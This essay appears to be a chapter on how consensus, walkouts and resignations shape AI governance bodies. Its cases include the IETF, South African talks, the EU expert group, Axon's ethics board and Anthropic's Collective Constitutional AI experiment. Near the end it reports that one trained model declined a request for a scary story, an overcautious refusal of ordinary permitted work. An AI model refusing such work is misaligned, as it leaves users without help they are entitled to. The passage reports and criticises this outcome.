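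### Rough consensus: answering an objection without satisfying it

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the technical standards behind email and the web, avoids formal votes. Anyone can join one of its working groups by subscribing to a mailing list, so there is no defined electorate, and a company could swamp a vote by signing up its own staff. Instead, the chair judges whether the group has reached "rough consensus".

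Pete Resnick explained rough consensus in a 2014 memo, RFC 7282. The group has to answer an objection but doesn't have to satisfy the objector. Suppose an engineer warns that a design will fail on slow connections. Her colleagues must either fix the design or explain why the failure is rare enough to accept. Once they have seriously considered the point, the chair can declare rough consensus even if the engineer still disagrees.

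Resnick argues that a proposal with a hundred supporters and five objectors may still fail if the five have found a flaw that nobody has dealt with. A proposal with only five supporters may pass if the hundred people objecting are only repeating a complaint that the group has already answered. Chairs sometimes ask people in a meeting to hum for or against a proposal, which lets them gauge support without counting votes. Members can appeal if they think the chair has judged wrongly.

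Rough consensus reduces the reward for stubbornness that worried Buchanan and Tullock, because a member who holds out gains nothing once her colleagues have answered her objection. Unlike majority rule, it also protects a lone member who has a good point.

A rule that lets the chair decide whether an objection has been answered would be harder to apply to an AI model's values than to an engineering design. Engineers can often build a design and see whether it fails. If a member objects that a model which flatters lonely people will harm them, her colleagues can look for evidence. If she objects that flattery is dishonest even when it does no harm, they can give reasons for disagreeing, but the chair cannot test whose reasons are better. The chair could still check that the group had discussed the objection and written a reply. That is a modest protection, and it depends on trusting the chair,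 whom an AI company would probably appoint.

### Sufficient consensus in South Africa

South African politicians negotiated the end of apartheid under a rule called "sufficient consensus". At the Convention for a Democratic South Africa, which opened in December 1991, and in the multiparty talks of 1993, delegates looked for general agreement first. If they couldn't find it, the chair could declare that enough parties agreed for the talks to move on.

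The "sufficient consensus" rule in South Africa's constitutional talks set no percentage. In practice, it required agreement between the two parties without which no settlement could hold, the governing National Party and Nelson Mandela's African National Congress (ANC). Each had a veto and could stop the talks, but the smaller parties could not, even if they all combined.

In mid-1993, the negotiators set 27 April 1994 as the date of the first election open to all races. The Inkatha Freedom Party, whose supporters were mainly Zulu, and the Conservative Party, which represented the white right, opposed the decision. When the chair declared sufficient consensus, both walked out. The government of KwaZulu, a territory that Inkatha controlled, challenged the ruling in court and lost.

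The remaining parties agreed on an interim constitution that November. Inkatha joined the election only about a week before voting began, so officials had to add it to the already printed ballot papers with stickers. Inkatha won about a tenth of the national vote. The Conservative Party boycotted the election.

The talks therefore survived two walkouts and produced a constitution that came into force, which a unanimity rule would almost certainly have prevented. But political violence killed thousands of people during the negotiations, much of it between supporters of Inkatha and the ANC, and nobody can say how many more or fewer would have died under a rule that gave Inkatha more say. Sufficient consensus also gave more weight to a party's power than to its numbers or its reasons. An AI company that required it might well give a veto to its engineers, as Google's staff had in effect in 2019,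 but not to its users.

### How Europe's red lines disappeared

An informal veto can work without anyone declaring a result. In 2018, the European Commission appointed a 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI to write ethics guidelines and then recommend policies. Klöver and Fanta interviewed several members for *No red lines*, including Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. Metzinger said that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were assigned to define "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens as in China, automatically identifying people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal what they are.

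According to Metzinger, industry representatives then pressed the group to remove the term from the whole document. By his account, as summarised in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021), they wanted a "positive vision" for AI. The group planned to reach "consensus in principle" on the chapters in February 2019. On 19 March, in slides for a European Parliament event, Metzinger (2019) wrote that there were "no non-negotiable Red Lines any more". The final guidelines, published on 8 April, used the words "concerns" and "tensions" instead.

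Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, gave a similar account. She said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby group DigitalEurope, made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta, so the best-known version of events comes from the side that lost. A defender of the change could say that voluntary guidelines are a poor place for prohibitions, since the companies most likely to cross a red line would not sign up. Metzinger partly agreed, because he wanted binding and enforceable rules, but he accused industry of using the ethics debate to delay them.

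Pressure came from academics as well as industry. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the guidelines kept a section on long-term risks such as superintelligence and artificial consciousness. Floridi is the philosopher who soon afterwards declined to resign from Google's council. The group cut the section to a footnote recording that some members took such risks seriously and many others thought them unrealistic. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, adds that he and Metzinger worked together on some late passages, which the group did not adopt.

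Drafting by consensus favoured members who wanted less text. When members can't agree on a sentence, the easiest way to finish is to delete it, so any member who kept objecting could remove a red line. Metzinger had no equivalent power to keep one in. He could only have rejected the whole document, which he considered the best in the world on its subject. In *Der Tagesspiegel*, a German newspaper, he called it "a compromise of which I am not proud" (the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces extracts).

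A majority vote might not have saved the red lines either. Klöver and Fanta count 23 members from companies and three from lobbying associations, or 26 of the 52. If all 26 had voted together, the other members could have tied but not won. Bergmann's vote might have broken the tie, but only if everyone outside industry had supported his list. The Commission had shaped the result when it chose the members, and it kept a similar balance afterwards. Breton (2022), in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, put the final membership at 50, with 23 from industry and six from civil society.

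The same group soon restored some of the red lines. In June 2019, it recommended a ban on scoring citizens, according to Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019). *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) notes that these recommendations used the phrase "red lines", but expresses doubt that EU institutions would act on them.

EU lawmakers did act on several items on Metzinger and Bergmann's list. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans social scoring and some kinds of biometric surveillance, and requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system (Verfassungsblog, 2024). The European Parliament passed it by majority and the member states by qualified majority, so no company or lobby group had a formal veto. The Act does not cover military uses of AI, so it does not restrict research on autonomous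 weapons, which was also on the list.

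## Exit: why members leave and when others follow

Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw from Europe's expert group on AI, and the group reduced the section they disliked to a footnote. Such a threat works only if the people in charge believe it and would rather change the text than lose the member. In other cases, members leave without bargaining, and sometimes most of the others follow.

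*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, gives the standard account of how members respond when they are unhappy with an organisation. They can leave, which he calls exit, or stay and complain, which he calls voice. Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes them slower to leave and gives their complaints more time to work. People also take complaints more seriously from a member who could leave. But the members who care most about quality, and who would have complained most effectively, tend to leave first.

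Hirschman also saw that people can't fully leave some things. Parents who move their child to a private school still live among people educated in state schools. Similarly, someone who resigns from a technology company's ethics board will still encounter its products, so she has to ask whether she can do more about them from outside than from inside.

### A member's choice

A member does better to stay if

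p × V + B > C + A

- p is the chance that her presence changes the outcome.
- V is how much that change is worth to her.
- B is what she gains from membership itself, such as information and contacts.
- C is the cost of being associated with the body.
- A is what she could achieve by acting outside it.

Suppose an adviser values stopping a product at 100 and thinks she has a 20% chance of tipping the decision. Staying gives her 20 from that chance and 10 from membership, for a total of 30. Leaving is worth 25, because she would avoid the 15 she loses by being associated with the company and could achieve 10 by campaigning instead. She therefore stays. If the company then ignores her advice and she halves her estimate of her chance, staying is worth only 20, so she leaves, even though she objects to the product no more strongly than before.

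An objection to another member mainly raises C. Losing a single decision lowers p only a little if the next one might go differently. An objection to the sponsor is the most likely to make a member leave, because it raises C and also lowers p for every future decision. Nobody can measure p and C well enough to predict a resignation, but a departing member's statement often shows which one changed.

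Resigning is usually final, whereas a member who stays can still resign later. This favours waiting and supports Floridi's reluctance to resign from Google's council "before even trying". But waiting can also weaken a member's objections. Hirschman discusses American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in government, hoping to moderate the next decision. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and could discount them in advance.

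### When one departure leads to another

When a member resigns, those who remain have more reason to leave. They look more like supporters of the sponsor, they have fewer allies, and they could join a group of critics whom journalists want to interview. Some may stay anyway because they think somebody critical has to.

Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) assigns each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does. In a council of eight whose members have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7, the first member leaves unprompted, the second leaves because one person has gone, the third because two have, and so on until all eight have left. If the second member's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first member still leaves, but nobody else will follow a single departure, and seven stay.

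The two councils are almost equally discontented, with average thresholds of 3.5 and 3.6. A sponsor that surveyed the members could hardly tell the councils apart. Observers are likely to misread the result, concluding that one whole council was in revolt and that the other had one difficult member.

Even good general knowledge of how such people behave would not be enough to predict how many will leave. Suppose each of the eight is equally likely to have any threshold from 0 to 7, independently of the others. In 34% of cases, nobody has a threshold of 0, so nobody leaves. All eight leave in 29% of cases (9^7 ÷ 8^8), and in the other 37% the departures stop partway.

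In Granovetter's model, people act one at a time, but council members can talk to one another first. Someone with a threshold of 2 should be willing to sign a resignation letter if at least two others sign it. The council that would have lost one member could therefore lose all eight through a joint letter, because each of them would see seven other names on it. A sponsor can rely on members' reluctance to be the second to leave only until they discuss resigning together.

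### Nine resignations at Axon

Axon, an American company called Taser until 2017, sells electric-shock weapons and body cameras to the police. It set up an AI Ethics Board of academics, lawyers, activists and former law enforcement officials, who could advise but not veto. Members had good reason to stay for several years. According to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the board helped keep facial recognition out of Axon's products and helped get a tool for collecting social media data withdrawn. Members also learned early what Axon was considering building.

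In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes more than a year of work on the idea. The board considered only the use it found most persuasive, which was as an alternative to a gun when an officer faces someone with a weapon. A Taser reaches about 25 feet, so the officer may use a gun instead, and a drone could spare both people a shooting. The board designed a trial with strict safeguards, including a lock that would prevent the Taser from firing until a supervisor confirmed that its use was allowed.

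They then voted eight to four against running even this trial. Supporters thought it could prevent some of the more than one thousand police killings in the United States each year. Opponents doubted that the safeguards would hold in police departments, which often fail to enforce their own policies and sometimes hire officers fired elsewhere for misconduct.

Less than three weeks later, on 2 June 2022, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones to stop school shootings. A gunman had just killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas. The drones would wait in school ceilings, and school cameras would help a remote pilot steer them. The board had never evaluated this use. Axon told the members shortly before the announcement. Barry Friedman, the chair, recalls in The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023)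 that he "begged" Smith to consult the board first.

Nine of the twelve members resigned. Published counts of the board's size differ, but nine people signed the statement by name, and the eight-to-four vote confirms the total of twelve. Only eight members had voted against the trial, so at least one of those who resigned had voted for it and must have left for some reason other than losing an argument about drones.

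The new plan set off the resignations, but the nine objected to the sponsor, Axon. They wrote that they had stayed when Axon rejected their advice before, but this time it had bypassed its commitment to consult them, and they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". Smith paused the project on Sunday 5 June, but they still published their resignations the next day. This fits their account, though it doesn't prove that nothing would have kept them, because Smith hadn't cancelled the project.

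Smith said he had paused the project "in light of feedback". One member had already told Reuters that nine were leaving, according to a Reuters report carried by Al Arabiya as *Axon halts Taser drone work* (2022). Friedman and colleagues say that the resignations caused the pause. On the leavers' account, resigning got the project paused within a weekend, after a year of study and a formal vote had not. Smith called it unfortunate that members had withdrawn before the company could address their technical questions, according to Barrett's *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (2022).

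The effect didn't last. The board disbanded, and in September 2022 Axon announced a new advisory council, led by an Axon executive vice president, to review a limited number of products a year. The Markup found no public reports from the new council, and the old board's reports had disappeared from Axon's website. In July 2023 the company bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of military drones. Axon was still exploring armed drones, though it had not shipped any.

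The Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) also announced a trial of facial recognition on Axon body cameras, six years after the board had persuaded the company to drop the technology. In an Associated Press report carried by Sentinel Colorado, Friedman objected that there had been too little public debate, testing and expert vetting. The old board might have approved a limited trial by then, but Axon no longer had to ask it, and Friedman could object only through the press.

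Confidentiality agreements also limited what the nine could say after they resigned. They had agreed not to disclose unreleased products, so their report could discuss the drone only because Axon had already made it public. If the company had gone ahead quietly, anyone who resigned could have told legislators little. Such agreements make it less useful to act from outside, which helps a sponsor keep members who would otherwise leave. Someone joining a council can reduce this effect by negotiating the right to explain a resignation.

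### Access Now leaves alone

A group of large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to bring companies and civil society together. By October 2020 it had more than 100 member organisations, over half of them non-profit, civic or human rights groups. That month the digital rights organisation Access Now resigned after about a year as a member.

When Access Now joined, it had hoped to help create and enforce "accountability mechanisms". In its resignation letter, it acknowledged that membership had given it the chance to learn from other members. But it found that the role of civil society was shrinking, and that the partnership had not changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society regularly. Access Now also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other technologies that allow mass surveillance, and saw no prospect that the partnership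 would agree. More governments were considering such bans, so it expected to achieve more elsewhere. In the inequality, p had turned out low and A was rising.

Terah Lyons, the partnership's executive director, replied in VentureBeat that changing an industry takes time and that the organisation had been running programmes for only two years. She pointed to Facebook's and Microsoft's participation in a contest to detect deepfakes. She also said that the partnership's work on fairness and transparency had influenced companies, but declined to name them. Without names, that claim could do little to answer Access Now's complaint that membership did not change companies.

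Access Now objected to the partnership's decision not to take a position on facial recognition. A different decision might not have kept the group, though, because it objected mainly to the partnership's mandate. Access Now wanted an approach based on human rights law and firm prohibitions, while the partnership looked for practices that both rights groups and companies such as Amazon, which sold facial recognition, could accept.

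The American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) had supported bans on facial recognition and were still members when Access Now left. They shared its opinion on the technology but had evidently decided differently about membership. The partnership carried on, and four months later *Partnership on AI 2020 Annual Report* (Finlay, 2021) presented it as a community spanning sectors and borders. Such an organisation can lose one member in a hundred without much disruption, whereas Axon's board lost three quarters of its members at once.

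### A walkout that made agreement easier

In February 2014 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, invited companies and privacy advocates to write a voluntary code for commercial facial recognition. They met eleven times. On 16 June 2015 nine advocates withdrew, including representatives of all the major privacy and consumer groups in the talks.

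Their joint statement, which EFF (2015) published, explains that they had wanted companies to ask people's permission before identifying them by their faces. Industry representatives would not agree that permission was necessary in any concrete case, even the most extreme one the advocates could think of, in which a company that people have never heard of tracks them down a public street and identifies them by name.

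The demand was moderate. EFF pointed out that Illinois and Texas already required companies to obtain consent. Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown University, one of the nine, told Computerworld that most leading companies turned on facial recognition only for customers who opted in. The trade associations in the talks defended a weaker standard than many of their members followed, perhaps because an association also has to protect its least careful member.

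The nine left together but disagreed about what was wrong. Bedoya blamed the associations, not the NTIA's process. He might have stayed if companies that already asked for consent had taken the associations' seats, so his objection was to the associations' view. Susan Grant of the Consumer Federation of America thought the process "inherently flawed" because companies had no incentive to accept limits on their business (Grant (2015), in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw*). New participants would not have resolved her objection, which was to the mandate to write a voluntary code. A sponsor that tried to win the group back by meeting Bedoya's objection could still have failed to win back Grant.

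The NTIA said it was disappointed, the talks had made good progress, and several other participants wanted to continue. Bedoya answered that without consumer groups, the process would be an "industry" one rather than a multistakeholder one. Carl Szabo, representing the trade group NetChoice, was optimistic and thought participants could soon start writing.

He was right, although it took another year. According to NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*, "a group of stakeholders" agreed on a set of best practices on 15 June 2016. U.S. PIRG's *So-called Multi-Stakeholder Process Was Skewed To Business* (2016) reproduces the critics' response. The best practices "encouraged" companies to "consider" matters such as whether enrolment was voluntary, but did not even encourage them to ask for consent.

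This is close to what Hirschman would predict. The members who cared most about consent left, and those who remained found it easier to agree. The talks passed two tests of survival by continuing and producing a text. But the text lacked the support of the people whose presence was supposed to make it more than an industry code. Those who had left used it only as evidence that the country needed privacy laws.

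EFF's record suggests that a member's threshold for leaving is not a fixed trait. EFF left the NTIA talks in 2015 but was still in the Partnership on AI when Access Now resigned in 2020. Jennifer Lynch, who signed the 2015 withdrawal statement for EFF, later joined Axon's AI ethics board and was one of the nine members who resigned from it in 2022.

### When an organiser can refill the seat

A citizens' assembly is much less vulnerable to a single departure. Few people outside know the members' names, and the organisers can replace anyone who leaves with an alternate, a volunteer who has agreed to stand by. A member who threatens to walk out over a recommendation has little bargaining power, because an alternate will bring the assembly back to 99 members by the next session.

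Dropout still matters because some groups leave more than others. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) examined records from 25 assemblies, three in the United States and 22 in Canada. Members were more likely to drop out if they were young, Indigenous or from a racial minority, or if they had insecure housing or little formal education. Many members leave just before the first session or fail to appear. The number of dropouts varies a lot, and one of the American assemblies lost only one person. People who have arrived seem to stay, at least for a short event. The Dallas weekend lost three of its 526 participants, or 0.6%.

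Organisers have to choose alternates before they know who will leave. Some select a second assembly with the same quotas and pay its members to attend the first day. This wastes places on groups that seldom drop out. Suppose an assembly has 10 members under 30, each with a 20% chance of leaving, and 30 older members, each with a 5% chance. The organisers can afford four alternates. If they copy the assembly's proportions, they will choose one young person and three older ones, and will have a 35% chance of being able to replace every leaver with someone from the same age group. Choosing two of each would raise that chance to 55%.

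Real assemblies have quotas on many traits at once, and a single alternate may have to stand in for any of several people. Assos and colleagues deal with this in three steps:

1. They use past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out from traits such as age and education.
2. A computer flips a weighted coin for every member to simulate who leaves, and repeats this 300 times.
3. A program searches the pool for the set of alternates that would, on average across the 300 simulations, leave the assembly closest to its quotas after the best possible replacements.

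A program can define "closest" by whether the assembly meets every quota exactly, or by the size of each shortfall or excess. Assos and colleagues proved that a tiny error in the estimated chances can ruin the choice of alternates under the first definition, but under the second, the damage grows only in proportion to the error.

They tested the method on the three American assemblies. When they simulated dropouts using their own estimates as the true chances, the method needed only half as many alternates as members to do as well as choosing from the whole pool after the dropouts. That test favours the method because it assumes the estimates are right. When they used the actual dropouts, no method was clearly best. Copying the quotas usually did badly, but in two of the three assemblies, the best results came from a version of the method that assumed everyone was equally likely to leave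 instead of using the estimates. The method's way of choosing combinations of traits therefore looks useful already, but its predictions of who will leave need better data.

The method also gives up some of the protection of a lottery, because a program that looks for the best alternates may always pick the same people from a given pool. An opponent could then say that the organisers' software had chosen them. Assos and colleagues suggest drawing at random among several good sets of alternates, though this may mean accepting a slightly worse set. Replacements are a weak point in any case. In 2018, Ireland's assembly excluded seven replacements whom a recruiter had found through friends and family.

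### Why people leave an assembly

Assos and colleagues suggest illness, childcare, work and transport as likely reasons for dropping out, and note that people with less money find such problems harder to overcome. This fits the pattern of who leaves, but it is conjecture, because they had records of who left but not why. It would be useful to know how many members leave because they can't stand the other members or think the process is rigged, though those who do may well tell the organisers that they have to work.

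Their method assumes that members drop out independently. That is reasonable before the first session, because people who have never met can't follow one another out. If 40 members each have a 10% chance of leaving, about four will leave, and the chance of losing ten or more is only about 1 in 200. Granovetter's model becomes more relevant once members have spent several weekends together, made friends and perhaps started a group chat. Ten people who think the expert evidence is biased could then leave together, and a plan based on independent dropouts would have too few alternates to replace them.

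Alternates can also restore an assembly's demographic balance without restoring its range of opinion. Suppose that ten of 99 members hold an unpopular view, and that five of them leave because of how the others treat them. If one person in ten in the pool of alternates holds the view, the assembly will have, on average, only 5.5 members who hold it after the five are replaced, even though it again has the right numbers of women and pensioners. Organisers could detect this by recording members' opinions at the start and comparing those who left with those who stayed. They should also interview leavers, preferably through someone who doesn't work for the sponsor.

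### Refusing to join

Some objectors refuse to take part from the start. In 2012 the Irish government set up a Convention on the Constitution with 66 citizens chosen by lottery and 33 politicians, and invited parties from Northern Ireland. The two main unionist parties, which want Northern Ireland to remain in the United Kingdom, declined. They had little reason to help revise the constitution of a state they did not want to join. The convention went ahead without them, and in a 2015 referendum voters approved its proposal to allow same-sex marriage.

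Scotland's first minister, Nicola Sturgeon, announced a Citizens' Assembly of Scotland in April 2019, in the same speech as her plans for another independence referendum. The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats refused to take part because they thought the assembly was meant to promote independence. Members were chosen by lottery, so the boycott left no seats empty and Conservative voters could still accept an invitation. The assembly published its recommendations in January 2021, but the boycott had given the two parties a reason to ignore them.

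How much a boycott matters depends largely on whether the boycotters will later have power over the result. An earlier Scottish body, the Constitutional Convention of 1989, drew up plans for a Scottish parliament. The Conservatives opposed a parliament, and the Scottish National Party objected that the convention would not consider independence, so neither took part. Labour did, and after winning the British election of 1997 it held a referendum and created a parliament largely on the convention's plan.

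The Irish Convention of 1917 failed to find the settlement for Ireland that the British government had asked for. Sinn Féin, the party that wanted a republic, stayed away. By the time the convention reported in April 1918, conscription and unionist opposition had already damaged its chances. That December, Sinn Féin, which had never agreed to the convention's proposals, won 73 of Ireland's 105 seats in the British parliament.

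The UN's scientific panel on AI may face a milder form of this problem, because the American government opposed the panel. American experts still took seats on it, much as Conservative voters could in Scotland.

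## Collective constitutions: how disputed rules are filtered out

Participants in a collective constitution never meet, so they have no fellow members to object to or walk out on. The organisers deal with unacceptable views by choosing which statements reach the final text.

The best-documented case is the 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. It is dated, because it used small models from that year and Anthropic's constitution has since changed form. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* describes the earlier constitution as a concise list of principles and the 2026 text as an extended explanation of why Claude should behave in certain ways, which people can't easily vote on one sentence at a time. But the Collective Intelligence Project still uses the experiment's method of scoring statements, and the organisers published enough detail for outsiders to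 see what the method removes.

### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region. Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 starter statements to show what a usable rule looked like, and participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding any. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each.

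The researchers turned the statements into a constitution in five steps:

1. Moderators cut the list to 275 statements.
2. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted.
3. The researchers scored each statement by its support in both groups and kept the highest scorers, down to a score of 0.723 out of 1.
4. They merged statements that repeated one another.
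5. They reworded the results as instructions for comparing two answers. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

Anthropic trained one model on the resulting 75 principles and another on the 58 principles its employees had put together, keeping everything else the same. The two texts share roughly half their ideas. The public version puts more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and it more often describes good behaviour than forbids bad behaviour.

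### Who and what dropped out before the count

The researchers admitted only people who said they had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. Pilots without this condition had drawn confused and off-topic entries. Huang and colleagues thought the condition would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But the condition required more than having heard of it, so it probably excluded more than the remaining 42%. A tenant whose landlord uses a chatbot to answer questions has a stake in the chatbot's rules even if she has never read an article about AI.

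Moderation removed about three quarters of the statements. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own 2023 account, reports that the Collective Intelligence Project did this alone, using criteria fixed in advance. The project removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly phrased or technically impossible, and rewrote some it could save. Huang and colleagues don't count the removals by reason, so a reader would have to go through the published data to learn how many statements were removed for being hateful.

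Polis moderators remove an offensive statement but let the participant who wrote it keep voting, which is an advantage over Google's handling of Kay Coles James. Nobody has to decide whether the participant is a reasonable person, and other participants don't have to argue with them. But the participant gets no chance to explain themselves or hear why others object, and the moderators decide the matter instead of putting it to a vote.

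Some of their judgements were debatable, as Anthropic acknowledges. One of the statements they removed would have kept AI from people with criminal records. It was fair to call this unworkable, since a written constitution provides no way to check anyone's record. But the statement was also an opinion about who deserves access to a useful technology, and participants might have rejected it by a large margin if they had seen it. Removing it spared them an unpleasant statement but left no evidence of how they would have voted.

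Moderators allowed a vote on one politically charged objection, that AI "should not be trained with the principles of DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), but too few participants agreed with it for it to pass. Its supporters lost a vote, which is easier to accept than having a moderator delete the proposal.

### A soft veto

The score that Huang and colleagues used is called group-aware consensus. For a statement s and opinion groups 1 to k, it is

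GAC(s) = P₁(s) × P₂(s) × … × Pₖ(s)

where P₁(s) is the estimated chance that a random member of group 1 agrees with the statement, and so on. The score runs from 0, when nobody in at least one group agrees, to 1, when everybody in every group does. Multiplying the shares gives each group the same weight, however small it is.

Suppose there are two groups and everyone in the larger one agrees with a statement. The score then equals the share of the smaller group that agrees, which has to reach 72.3%. If the smaller group makes up a fifth of participants, just over 27.7% of it, or about 5.5% of all participants (0.277 × 0.2), can keep the statement out. A small and fairly united minority therefore has a soft veto, although no participant has a formal right to block anything.

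The table shows how far the result can differ from a simple vote count. The larger group has 80% of participants and the smaller group has 20%.

| Larger group agreeing | Smaller group agreeing | All participants agreeing | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 72% | 94.4% | 0.72 | Left out |
| 93% | 100% | 94.4% | 0.93 | Included |
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Included |
| 75% | 100% | 80% | 0.75 | Included |

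A statement with 94.4% support can be rejected while one with 80% support is accepted. That is defensible if the 5.6% who did not agree share an outlook that the majority would otherwise always outvote. It is harder to defend if they were merely unsure. The score counts only agreement, so a "pass" vote lowers it as much as a "disagree" vote.

The veto is also limited to groups that the software identifies. It groups people who vote alike across many statements, and those with the most to lose from a particular rule may not vote alike. For example, about ten of the 1,002 participants might have been transgender. If they were spread across both groups and all voted against a rule on gender identity, they would have lowered its support by about one percentage point. The method protects a broad faction much better than it protects a member who has to defend her own equal standing, which was the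 concern of Google's employees.

Under the economist Hervé Moulin's "proportional veto", a fifth of the voters can strike out up to about a fifth of the options, whereas a fifth of the participants in the 2023 experiment could in principle have blocked all 275 statements. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) adapt Moulin's idea to deciding which options a society should accept. In the version they favour, a minority's power to block an option depends on how many people approve of that option. Group-aware consensus has a crude form of the same property. If only 80% of the larger group agrees with a statement, the smaller group has to reach 90% agreement instead of 72%.

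### Who sets the number of groups and the cut

More groups make the test harder even if nobody changes a vote. At a cut of 0.723, a statement with equal support everywhere needs:

| Number of groups | Agreement needed in each |
|---|---|
| 2 | 85% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 94% |

A statement that 87% of every group supports would therefore pass with two groups (0.76) and fail with three (0.66). Organisers could remove this effect by taking the square root of the score for two groups, the cube root for three, and so on. The 2023 cutoff would then be 0.85 however many groups the software found.

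In 2023 the researchers let Polis's standard method determine the number of groups. The software placed participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who had voted alike close together, and found two clusters. The organisers could not easily have rigged this result, but the map depends on which statements people could vote on, and the organisers had chosen the starter statements and moderated the rest.

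The researchers set the cutoff by counting 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and taking the top-scoring public statements until they also had 95. The lowest score among them was 0.723. They wanted a text of similar length because they knew the training method worked on Anthropic's, and because it made the two models easier to compare. But this meant that the number of ideas in a document written by Anthropic's employees determined how much opposition a public rule could face and still be included. If that document had contained 150 ideas, rules with more opposition would have been included.

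The cutoff was also too precise for the number of votes. If the votes had been spread evenly over the 275 statements, each statement would have received at most 139, with about 28 of them from a group that made up a fifth of the participants. If everyone in the other group agreed with a statement, it would pass with 21 supporters out of those 28 (75%) but fail with 20 (71%), so one person's vote could decide whether a rule shaped the model. Organisers could list the borderline statements and ask more people about them before closing the process.

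Huang and colleagues considered keeping every statement and giving the higher-scoring ones more influence in training. This would have removed the need for a cutoff, but it would also have trained the model on rules that one group largely rejected.

### What the filter took out

The researchers labelled eight of their 21 starter statements "potentially controversial" before the vote. The final text appears in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, and seven of the eight have no clear counterpart there. They would have had the AI:

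- respect non-Western perspectives
- put the needs of marginalised communities first
- correct historical injustices
- protect free speech even when the content might offend
- put the common good before individual rights
- put individual liberty before collective welfare
- support democracy

The eighth was about conspiracy theories, and a similar principle did make it into the constitution. By contrast, at least nine of the other thirteen starter statements appear there in nearly the same words, including those about being helpful, not being threatening, and not endorsing torture.

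The researchers wrote the two statements on the common good and individual liberty, though Huang and colleagues present them as an example of "conflicting public statements" that failed for lack of consensus. If 80% of one group preferred the common good and 80% of the other preferred liberty, each statement would score only 0.16 (0.8 × 0.2), and neither would enter the constitution.

Huang and colleagues measured how evenly participants split on each statement, from 0 for complete agreement or complete rejection to 1 for an even split. The median was low, at 0.25, which matches a statement that 85% support, 10% oppose and 5% pass on. They conclude that public participation "could potentially transcend partisan divides". That may be right, but many participants had proposed that an AI should be kind, honest or reliable, and few people of any party would vote against that.

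Removing disputed statements did not make the remaining principles consistent, either. One favours the response "most likely to go along with the flow of conversation and questions without filter", while another favours the least dangerous or hateful response. Participants could support both because nobody asked them to choose between them. Huang and colleagues concede that they left such trade-offs "up to the model".

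When asked for "a very scary story about death", the model trained on Anthropic's principles began a story about a girl alone at home, while the model trained on the public's principles, which include choosing the least scary response, declined. Participants probably imagined a menacing chatbot when they agreed that AI shouldn't be scary. Some would surely have objected to a ban on ghost stories, but they never saw an example of the rule in use.

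### How the trained model performed

The public's model did about as well as the one trained on Anthropic's principles:

| | Public principles | Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The ratings use the Elo scale and are based on 500 comparisons for each pair of models. A gap of 22 points means people would prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call this difference only just significant, while Anthropic had earlier reported no significant difference.

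The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and improved especially clearly on disability. It was also more willing to answer a contested question that evidence can settle. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why it wasn't, while the other model declined to give a view. The public's model declined questions of political opinion more often, so its answers were two to three percentage points less similar to those of Americans across the whole political spectrum. Both models' answers remained closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives.

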